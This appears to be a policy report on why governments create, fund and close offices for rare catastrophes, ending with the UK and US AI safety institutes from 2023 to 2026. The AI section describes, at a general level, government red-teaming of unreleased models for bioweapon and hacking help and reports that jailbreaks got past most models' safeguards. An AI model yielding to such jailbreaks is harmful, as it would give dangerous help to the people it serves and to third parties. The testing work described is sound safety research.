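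The error mattered because Britain based its preparations on the scenario. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospitals and other health services, the inquiry also criticised Britain for planning to cope with a disease rather than to stop it spreading. As a result, Britain had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly.

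The choice of scenario doesn't explain everything, because the government did not prepare adequately even for the risk that was near the top of the list and that officials had studied most. A 2016 government exercise on a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, raised questions about quarantine, protective equipment and testing in the community. An influenza exercise the same year found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. One participant told the Lords committee that the government lacked the will to act on this finding while it was busy with Brexit.

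### What the inquiries asked for

The Lords committee reported in December 2021, after hearing from 85 witnesses. It found that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging events, that officials kept too much of it secret, and that nobody checked whether departments had prepared. Hargreaves's secretariat could press a department to act but had no power to audit its plans.

The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would be led by a Chief Risk Officer and sit outside any ministry. It would set standards, audit departments and publish its own analysis. Some witnesses wanted a minister for resilience instead. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, told the committee that a minister would be "starved of funds in just the same way for just the same reasons", because no such minister could make the Treasury pay for something that wasn't happening.

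In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government agreed to assess some risks over five years and to treat slow-moving ones separately. It put off a decision on the new office, partly because it did not want to weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk.

Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry went further, recommending that the lead-department system be abolished for emergencies that affect the whole country and that the Cabinet Office take charge of preparing for them. It also wanted officials to consider several scenarios for each risk instead of a single worst case. REHIS, the Scottish institute for environmental health, reported that the inquiry had also called for an independent statutory body, which made it the second inquiry in three years to ask for something similar.

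### What changed in Britain

Ministers changed the committees first. In July 2024 the prime minister set up a National Security Council (Resilience) to oversee longer-term preparation. The UK government (2025) said that the Cabinet Office and the lead departments had since revived the arrangements for managing each catastrophic risk, in some cases by jointly chairing boards. This gives the centre of government a larger role but keeps the lead departments.

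The units below the ministers have been less stable. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office separated preparation from crisis response by creating a Resilience Directorate and a COBR Unit, named after the rooms where ministers meet in emergencies. The UK government (2023) said that this gave both tasks more stability. But in June 2026 a minister told MPs that a COBR Directorate led the whole resilience system (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026), so the separation may not have lasted. If so, staff who prepare for rare disasters again work in the unit that handles current emergencies, which are likely to take priority.

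The register itself has improved more clearly. Since 2025 officials have updated entries whenever the evidence changes, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition has 95 entries, seven of them new, including interference in elections and other democratic processes (Defence Online (2026)). Its pandemic entry now covers an unknown "disease X" that makes half the population ill, with a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years. The entry doesn't assume the disease will be influenza, but it still describes a single worst case.

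Improving a risk's entry in the register does not guarantee better plans for it. In March 2026, fourteen years after severe space weather was added to the public register, the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond to a severe solar storm, and that there had been few exercises to test their plans.

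### An American law without an office

The United States took up the idea later, in 2022, when Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. Congress included a version of it in that December's defence law as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, but dropped the committee. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. It names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

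The act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to report on catastrophic risks within a year and then every ten years. It asks for experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, and for estimates of particular threats where these would be credible. After the first report, the government must add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to its emergency plans, covering basic needs such as food and water, and the Department of Homeland Security must test it in an exercise. The act created no standing office for this work, so it fell to officials who were already responsible for dealing with hurricanes and floods.

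The department turned to a research centre that RAND runs for it. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, appeared in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It reviewed what was known about the likelihood and consequences of six threats, how each might change over the next decade and how uncertain the evidence was.

They concluded that human activity had been raising the total risk and would probably keep raising it. They saw little reason to expect a change in how often supervolcanoes erupt or large asteroids hit, although people can now do something about asteroids. The risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were growing or could grow, depending on technology and on how well governments cooperate. They treated AI mainly as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone develop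 a biological weapon.

The six kinds of evidence are hard to combine. Geologists can count past eruptions, but there is no such record for nuclear wars between great powers or disasters caused by advanced AI. Any estimate of the total risk therefore depends mostly on judgement about the threats with the least data.

RAND recommended a larger federal research programme and more international cooperation, but no agency was mainly responsible for acting on this. In March 2025 President Trump ordered White House officials to produce a national risk register within 240 days. The register was meant to quantify natural and man-made risks to infrastructure and guide federal budgets. This purpose is more practical than the 2022 act's but narrower, since a failed harvest can kill people without damaging any infrastructure.

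### How AI joined the natural hazards

AI entered these documents largely through people who study catastrophic risks as a single category. The Lords committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. Its members included Martin Rees, an astronomer who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes Penny Mordaunt, then a minister, naming AI, hostile acts and natural disasters as threats to humanity's prospects. In the foreword to the 2023 register, the UK government (2023) mentioned AI as a source of both opportunities and risks.

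A general list made this easier. AI needed no past disaster to qualify, only a plausible argument that it could do enormous harm.

The British government, however, classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, rather than placing it on the grid with earthquakes and pandemics. Chronic risks are continuous problems that do their damage gradually. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied only that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic one (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The 2026 guide keeps that classification and asks officials to consider how AI could worsen sudden events such as cyberattacks.

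Classifying AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or fraud. It fits loss of control less well, because that could happen suddenly, and chronic risks have no likelihood scores to compare with those of other disasters.

### Whether a joint office would work

The best argument for a joint office is that different disasters often need the same remedy. Suppose an emergency food programme costs $100 million a year and would save $60 billion if harvests failed worldwide. Suppose also that three kinds of disaster could each cause such a failure, and each has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. An agency responsible for just one of them would reject the programme because it would expect to save only $60 million a year, but an office responsible for all three would expect to save $180 million and should accept it. Largely the same reasoning applies to backup power. Rees told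 the Lords that the country increasingly relied on vulnerable global networks for food (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023)). Many kinds of disaster could break those networks.

A joint office would also depend less on the latest disaster. If it covered ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance in a year, at least one would strike in about 33% of four-year terms, compared with 3.9% for a single risk. Politicians would be more likely to see it do something useful. But the more frequent disasters might take up most of its time, leaving very rare ones neglected again.

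The greater weakness of a joint office is that it would probably have little political support. Geologists spent years asking for an earthquake programme, and drug companies had contracts to defend. A few research centres study catastrophic risks in general, but they are small, and no industry depends on their work. A joint office might also have little to run. Agencies such as NASA and the USGS already have the telescopes, seismometers and specialists, and they would probably resist handing over money or authority. That would leave the new office to coordinate their work, which is roughly what the White House pandemic office did before it ran out of staff.

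The Lords' proposal avoids some of these problems, since an auditor doesn't need its own telescopes and publicly criticising departments is part of its job. But it would not control their budgets, so Letwin's objection about the Treasury would still apply to the departments it audited. British officials also pursue shared remedies without a new office. They use the register to plan for consequences common to many disasters, such as the loss of essential services, and maintain stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in several.

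## Which explanations fit the cases, and why some offices last

The table below compares six American programmes. Each waiting time runs from the first detailed proposal to the first law or formal instruction from Congress. For space weather, it starts when work on the 2020 act began, because the forecast centre is much older than any law about it.

| | Earthquakes | Volcano warnings | Asteroids | Pandemic drugs and vaccines (BARDA) | Space weather | White House pandemic office |
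|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First influential assessment | 1965 | 2005 | 1992 | None agreed; officials used scenarios | 2008 | None needed after COVID-19 |
| Triggering event | Alaska 1964, San Fernando 1971 | Kīlauea 2018 | Near miss 1989, comet hits Jupiter 1994 | Anthrax letters 2001, Hurricane Katrina 2005 | Quebec blackout 1989 | COVID-19 |
| Main advocates | Frank Press, USGS geologists, Senator Cranston | USGS, Senator Murkowski | David Morrison, Representative Brown | Joshua Lederberg, Senator Burr | Forecasters, Colorado members of Congress | Senators Murray and Burr |
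| Law | 1977 | 2019 | 1998 instruction, 2005 act | 2006 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Years from proposal to law | 12 | 14 | 6 | 1 | About 5 | Under 2 |
| Host | USGS and three other agencies | USGS | NASA | Health department | NOAA | The White House |
| Recent budget | $94.9 million at the USGS (2026) | $37.5 million for all volcano work (2026) | $300 million for the telescope alone (2026) | About $1.8 billion (2026) | Nearly $350 million across agencies (2019) | About $2 million (2024) |
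| State in late 2026 | Running, authorisation expired | Running, warning system incomplete | Running, telescope on schedule | Running, some legal powers on short extensions | Running, new satellite in orbit | One official, who may have left |

The two health programmes got their laws within two years, while the others took between five and fourteen. This is probably partly because Congress moves faster when people are dying, but deaths alone don't explain the difference. The Alaska and San Fernando earthquakes together killed 195 people, and geologists still waited twelve years for a law.

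### A commission and an office that failed

Explaining why some programmes succeeded requires comparing them with programmes that failed. Two failures are useful for this because each had several of the same advantages as the successes.

The first concerns the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear weapon exploded about 40 to 400 km above the country, which could damage electronics and power grids. Congress set up a commission on this threat in its defence law for fiscal 2001. The nine commissioners included experts on nuclear weapons and on infrastructure. In 2008 they published more than 90 recommendations, by the count of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Most were for the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016) found that agencies had acted on some, but that no single federal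 programme was responsible for electromagnetic threats. The Department of Homeland Security had not settled who within it was responsible.

Congress revived the EMP Commission in November 2015 and funded it the next month. In the preface to their *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018), the commissioners complained that the Pentagon had been slow to provide funds, security clearances and contractors. They could not meet until January 2017, and their mandate expired that June, so they lost about thirteen of their nineteen months. Peter Vincent Pry, the commission's chief of staff, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2017 that the Pentagon had stopped funding the commission on 30 September. He said neither the Pentagon nor the Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to continue it.

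Both accounts come from the commission, and the Pentagon might describe events differently. Congress reactivated the commission a few months after it closed, according to Legal Insurrection's *President Trump and Congress plan a defense against EMP attacks*. President Trump's 2019 order on electromagnetic pulses then adopted part of the commission's agenda. But experts had advocated for seventeen years without getting a dedicated office.

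The other failure is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress founded in 1972 to give it early notice of the benefits and harms of new technology. The office did not specialize in catastrophes, but it had a similar problem because much of its work was about harm that had not happened yet. It produced about 750 reports and background papers under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. In 1995 a new Republican majority eliminated its funding. The office cost less than $25 million a year at the time, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a report by Daniel Schuman and Zachary Graves for Harvard's Ash Center, called the saving largely symbolic.

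The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records that some critics thought the office's reports too slow for the pace of legislation, some thought them biased, and many thought other organisations already did the same work. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, told Duffany (2025) in *Bring back the OTA* that the office had also made enemies through its work on Reagan's missile defence programme. So the office had users who could have defended it, but some of the most powerful disliked the work it gave them.

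Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the OTA, which makes the office an extreme case of hollowing out. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. A bill to modernise the office attracted 51 co-sponsors in that Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. The GAO has taken over much of the work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology division with plans to grow from 49 to 140 analysts, which makes it harder to argue that Congress needs the old office back.

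### What disasters explain

The disaster explanation best fits the American team that helps foreign governments with volcanoes, which was in place within about a year of the Nevado del Ruiz eruption. Space weather forecasting counts against this explanation, because government scientists were warning radio users decades before the Quebec blackout. The asteroid search also counts against it, because it began without any deaths to prompt it.

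Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the harm to be sudden, which would leave slow emergencies with little influence. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, have since proposed classifying emergencies more finely, by how fast the cases build up and how long the effects last. An earthquake is fast and short, COVID-19 was fast and long, and the H5N1 bird flu of the 2000s was slow and long.

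They also counted how often members of Congress mentioned emerging diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. An increase of only about eight human cases of bird flu worldwide was associated with roughly a third more entries in the official record of debates. Because the outbreak built up slowly, Congress had time to reorganise emergency health work and change the law on vaccine liability before a pandemic arrived. COVID-19 increased attention much more, but the eleven laws Congress passed in response between March and August 2020 dealt with relief, testing and keeping existing programmes going, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

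A slow threat may therefore lead to more preparation than a fast one, at least while the fast one lasts. This conclusion is tentative, because the bird flu money also followed the anthrax letters and Hurricane Katrina, and Congress did create the pandemic office in the third year of COVID-19.

Very large disasters might even hinder the creation of an office. *Defocusing disasters?*, by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, models a climate disaster that makes governments keener to limit climate change but also destroys output and forces them to pay for rebuilding. Under some conditions in the model, a more extreme disaster makes new climate policy less likely. The model is about expensive policies, and an office with a few dozen staff would hardly strain a budget after an earthquake. The model may be more relevant to the equipment such an office needs. After Kīlauea, Congress paid quickly for repairs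 but waited until 2022 to fund the new warning system.

The public may also be harder to shock than it used to be. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) used Google searches to compare interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. People searched significantly less for the later ones. The paper attributes this "narrative numbing" to political polarisation and to the flood of information and misinformation during the pandemic. But six hurricanes per period is a small sample, hurricanes differ greatly in where they land and how much they destroy, and people have changed where they look for news. Even if the result holds, it may matter little for programmes like the asteroid search, which never depended on widespread public alarm.

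### Experts and persistent politicians

Every programme in the table had experts asking for it, often for years. The asteroid survey fits this explanation best, since astronomers estimated the danger, drew up the plan and did much of the persuading. In these cases, policy entrepreneurs did much of their work in calm periods, writing plans that nobody had yet agreed to fund, although *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) describes them as pivotal in turbulent times.

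Expert support looks close to necessary for getting an office, but it is a poor guide to which proposals will succeed, because experts often fail. The EMP commissioners failed even though they had a mandate from Congress and access to classified information, and made more than 90 recommendations. Volcanologists have published careful estimates of the risk from huge eruptions, but no office is dedicated to their global effects.

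A determined politician can also help, but is not always enough. Murkowski's bills on volcano monitoring failed for a decade before one became law, and it is hard to see who else would have kept trying. The OTA has had persistent supporters too. Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, repeatedly proposed restoring its budget, and Mark Takano and others have continued the effort. One difference is that Murkowski wanted more instruments for an agency that already wanted them, and could put her bill into a popular package, whereas Takano needed Congress to revive an office that one party had deliberately closed.

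Presidents get more credit than they deserve, since both Clinton and Bush took up causes that other people were already pressing.

### Cheap tasks, security and willing hosts

A cheap first task with a countable result helped the asteroid programme enormously, but those advantages aren't always enough. For the volcano warning system, the USGS had a ranked list of volcanoes and a fairly cheap plan, yet the law took fourteen years and the full funding never came. BioShield had neither advantage, since it cost billions and nobody could measure how much safer each purchase made the country.

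BioShield had the advantage of a national security argument, which explains the growth of biodefence better than it explains any other case. The EMP commission is a counterexample. Its subject was a nuclear attack, and its staff told Congress that millions could die. Pry objected to calling such an attack "unlikely" and suggested "unknown" instead. "Unknown" is a reasonable description of a risk with no historical record, but it does little to help officials decide how much to spend.

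The health department could use money for bioterrorism because it already worked with laboratories and hospitals, and Lederberg's group had given it a list of things to buy. The EMP commission depended on the Pentagon, which, by the commissioners' account, took more than a year to get them to their first meeting. Most of the equipment at risk belonged to power companies, which would have had to change how they built and ran it.

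A willing host explains Britain's space weather centre particularly well, because the Met Office could add it cheaply to its existing service. The main exception is NASA's asteroid programme, which has grown because Congress kept pushing, even though NASA has often neglected it. Congress can apparently overcome an agency's reluctance if it cares enough.

Regular users matter for a similar reason. Space weather forecasting began because radio operators needed it, while no airline or power company needed an asteroid search. Users can also leave, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it stopped contributing to volcano monitoring.

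### Why a law often brings no money

The reasons a law passed may not explain how much funding followed. The 2005 asteroid target, the volcano warning system, BARDA, the space weather act and the White House pandemic office all began with little or no new money. Of the programmes in the table, only the earthquake programme has recently received more than its authorised amount.

Governments spent more when they had something specific to buy and people were waiting for it. Congress raised earthquake spending to build ShakeAlert, which three states wanted, and asteroid spending to build a telescope. BioShield, BARDA and Europe's HERA all buy from companies that want more contracts.

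Volcano monitoring also fits this explanation poorly, since seismometers are as easy to buy as telescopes. The most likely difference is how many people would notice the benefits. ShakeAlert sends warnings to phones across the West Coast, whereas new instruments on a remote Alaskan volcano mainly serve pilots and a few residents. A proposal can therefore pass Congress by unanimous consent and still have too few supporters when the appropriations committee divides the money.

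### When governments close agencies

Survival is a separate question, which political scientists have studied with many more cases. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) started from the fact that politicians who create an agency don't know how well it will behave. The politicians know how often agencies in general fail or defy them, but they learn about a particular agency only from its scandals and mistakes, which occur rarely and at random.

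In the model, politicians keep a running score for each agency:

score after t years = losses from this agency so far − (yearly losses from an average agency × t)

Politicians close the agency when the score first passes a threshold equal to the cost of closing the agency plus an allowance for the value of waiting. They wait for extra evidence because a closed agency is almost impossible to recreate.

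Suppose an average agency causes one unit of loss every five years and the threshold is 1.5. An agency with three one-unit failures in its first five years scores 3 − 1 = 2, so politicians will have closed it by then. An agency with no failures in that time scores −1, so it could have two the next day, reach a score of 1, and survive.

In this model, the risk of closure starts near zero because politicians have seen little of a new agency. The risk rises as failures accumulate and falls once the worst agencies have closed. In an older theory, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, agencies are most vulnerable right after their founding and become steadily safer as they gain supporters.

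Carpenter and Lewis tested these predictions on 398 US agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and agencies meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997, 227 of them (57%) had ended. The yearly risk of ending peaked about five years after founding, though some of their estimates put the peak as late as twelve years. Either result clearly contradicts Downs's expectation that the risk would fall steadily from the start.

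Agencies were closed less often when the deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis think this is because closing an agency costs money at first. The government has to pay off the staff, move the remaining duties and placate the agency's supporters. The evidence for the deficit effect is weaker in one of their three models once they control for how many new agencies appeared each year. The risk of closure was over 60% higher when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it rose further when control had passed completely from one party to the other. They estimate that agencies founded by law had about a third of the risk of those founded by executive order.

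The figure of 57% depends on what counts as an ending. Herbert Kaufman, who began this research in the 1970s, found that only 15% of the federal agencies of 1923 had disappeared by 1973, according to *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when there was no longer a boundary around the group of people in it. Lewis, whose data the 2004 paper uses, also counted as dead some agencies that had changed their name and function. Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 independent agencies and found that changing an agency's basic goals did not clearly affect its survival. Pressure from its surroundings did seem to matter, especially in what they call its adolescence, which is consistent with a risk of ending that peaks some years after founding.

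### Offices that are cheap to empty

Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal closures. They thought politicians rarely starved an agency without closing it, and that starvation often led to closure anyway. Leaving out starved agencies matters a lot for offices that deal with rare disasters. By their definition, the White House pandemic office was open throughout 2025, including the months when nobody worked there. The line between starving and closing an agency can also be unclear. They cite the OTA as an agency that Congress eliminated, although the law that established it is still in force.

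The model is still useful when applied to staffing instead of legal existence. Its threshold depends on the cost of emptying an office and the cost of refilling it, and both were tiny for the pandemic office. Most of its staff were on loan, so sending them home cost almost nothing. A president could also refill the posts later, as Trump did with one official in July 2026, so there was little reason to wait for more evidence before emptying them. This may explain why a founding law protected the office's name but not its staff. By contrast, cancelling NASA's asteroid telescope now would waste most of the money already spent on it, and restarting the project would be slow and expensive.

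The learning part of the model fits less well. The White House units usually lasted between two and seven years, roughly the age at which offices are most likely to close, but they closed when a new president or adviser arrived, not after a particular failure. Party turnover explains these closures better than a gradual discovery that the offices were bad.

The reasons an office lasts can also differ from the reasons it was created. Few of the users who defended the space weather centre in 2003 had played any part in its creation two generations earlier. There was a very strong reason to create the pandemic office, but that reason did not keep it staffed under a new president.

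### Ten quiet years

In the Carpenter and Lewis model, a long stretch without an embarrassing failure is evidence that an agency is better than average, because an average agency would have had one by then. But an office for a rare disaster would usually have a quiet decade even if it were useless, so that is only weak evidence that the office works.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A good office halves this to 0.5%, and a bad office changes nothing. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.995¹⁰ = 95.1% with the good office and 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% with the bad one. Ten quiet years therefore multiply the odds that the office is good by

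95.1 ÷ 90.4 ≈ 1.05.

A politician who started at 50% should now be about 51% confident that the office is good. It would take around 138 years without a disaster to double the original odds. A single disaster would cancel that gain, because it is half as likely under a good office as under a bad one and so halves the odds. Even good offices will sometimes have a disaster through bad luck.

Frequent work solves this problem. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80% of the time and a bad one 60%. If a forecaster gets eight out of ten right, the odds that it is a good one rise by a factor of

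(0.8 ÷ 0.6)⁸ × (0.2 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 2.5.

Ten forecasts are therefore more informative than 180 years without a disaster. The space weather centre can build up a record of that many forecasts within months. NASA can report how many asteroids it has found, which is a better measure of its survey than the fact that no asteroid has destroyed a city. The pandemic office had no similar measure of its work, apart from the opinion of the agencies it worked with.

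Politicians have more evidence than in the example, because they can also judge an office by its exercises, audits and plans. Some offices reduce the damage from a disaster without making it less likely, and people can observe that effect when a disaster happens. But both kinds of evidence matter only if somebody looks at them, and the earlier research on voters gives little reason to expect that many people will.

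### What six cases can't settle

Selection bias is the most serious weakness in all these comparisons. Suppose experts campaign for forty new offices and governments create five. A historian who studies only the five will find that every one had expert advocates and may conclude that expert advocacy works, although it failed 35 times out of 40. Including the EMP commission and the OTA corrects for this only slightly, because those failures left reports, hearings and angry former staff. Proposals that never reached a committee are much harder to find.

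Six programmes are also too few for seven explanations. If each explanation (a disaster, experts, a cheap and countable task, security, regular users, a willing host and an interested leader) is either present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and six programmes can cover at most six of them. Several explanations tend to occur together, since experts often work for the host agency and are usually the ones who interest the leader.

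The cases aren't independent, either. Burr wrote or co-wrote both health laws, the USGS runs two of the programmes, and bioterrorism funding made it easier to fund influenza work. Many of the best accounts come from people who took part and had reason to remember their own efforts as decisive. Nearly all the cases are American, so they reflect a system in which Congress votes money one year at a time and a new president replaces thousands of officials. British ministers, by contrast, can set up a unit without an act of Parliament.

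A better test would start with proposals instead of offices. Researchers could collect every bill introduced in Congress since about 1960 to create a programme on a rare disaster, and record who supported it, what it would cost and what had recently happened, before checking whether it passed. Murkowski's failed volcano bills would then count as separate attempts with the same sponsor and much the same plan, which would make it easier to see what had changed by 2019.

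## Government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments opened offices for AI much faster than they had for earthquakes or asteroids, although AI had not yet caused a disaster with mass casualties. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the technology behind it, and by early November Britain and the United States had both announced standing safety institutes.

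The two governments could set up their AI safety institutes quickly partly because neither passed a law to do so. After three years and three names, the American institute still has no law establishing it.

### How a British industrial project became a safety office

The British taskforce started with £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. At first, it was meant largely to help Britain build and use its own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that run chatbots.

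Its purpose changed within weeks, as prominent people in the field said publicly that they were frightened. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter, signed by thousands, asking companies to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 24 May. Six days later the three company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

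AI companies compared the risk from their own products to nuclear war, which makers of dangerous products rarely do. Sceptics suspected that the warnings were partly advertising, or a way to get rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Whatever the companies' motives, ministers who took the risk seriously did not have to fight the industry.

In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor in AI companies who had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to build "God-like" AI. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, advised Sunak and helped organise an international summit. Also in June, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed a national laboratory to test advanced AI, so the idea had support from both main parties before the institute existed.

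Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent years paying for research on catastrophic risks from AI when few governments were interested. This created a small group of specialists whom the taskforce could consult or hire. Critics complained that the group had too much influence, and that its worries about extinction were drawing attention away from more immediate harms such as discrimination.

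### Bletchley and the British institute

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

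The institute is an operating programme because its staff test models themselves. A company gives them access to an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards turned down. The staff ask it for help with tasks such as making a biological weapon, and specialists grade the answers. The staff also give it hacking problems on an isolated computer system and try to trick it into breaking its own rules (jailbreaking). They compare the results with those of earlier models and human experts and send the findings to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

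Britain's institute had trouble getting access to models from the start. Sunak announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not given access to unreleased models. In May 2024 the institute published its first results, on five models it did not name, and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Later that year, it and its American counterpart tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

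The institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, high for the civil service but much less than a leading AI company might pay. It still recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, probably in part because it let them work on models from several companies at once.

A new party took power in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Many observers saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. The work changed less than the new name suggests, since the institute had been testing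 AI models for weapons and hacking risks since 2023.

The institute's legal position is weaker than its budget. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Labour promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for companies that make the most powerful models, and ministers talked of giving the institute a basis in law, but they repeatedly delayed the bill. A minister can merge or close such a unit without asking Parliament, or rename it, as Kyle did.

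### The American institute under two presidents

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it in NIST, the standards laboratory that also leads the earthquake programme.

Seven of the companies had also helped by promising the White House in July 2023 that they would let outside experts test their models before release. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, championed the institute within the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, the research institute that later assessed catastrophic risks for Congress, had helped draft parts of Biden's order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

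The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That autumn, it and the British institute tested a new version of Anthropic's model Claude and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the institute's director left a few weeks later. But the administration kept the institute open. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation. The centre kept its agreements with companies and took on more work that suited the new administration, including evaluations of Chinese models.

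### A centre without a permanent director

The centre's troubles in 2026 mostly concerned leadership and independence. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. That is presumably Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST in May.

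The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

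The AI centre still has staff and an appropriation, so it has not been hollowed out as the White House pandemic office was. But if the centre publishes nothing, the public has very little evidence of what it is doing, and an acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to resist pressure.

The centre, which had dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, took its third name in 2026 because the president wanted to rename the technology. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In remarks at the end of September, Trump said he would officially call AI "superintelligence" and backed self-regulation by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) treated the new label as an attempt to improve AI's image. The government had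 adopted the label by November, though some experts found it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

### Ten million dollars, at most

Congress has given the American centre about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, by ABC News' estimate, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Congress set the same $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2024, the institute's first year, and has not raised it despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

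The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added in 2026, so the full figure overstates the damage to NIST's regular work. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists AI first among the investments it would protect.

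About $5 million of the increase was for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", the most capable models available. The administration requested this money in April, and by August members of Congress wanted to know why publication had stopped.

| Proposal or decision | Amount a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | In force until 30 September |
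| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million | Through committee |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million | Sponsor withdrew it |
| British institute, for comparison | About $80 million | Running |

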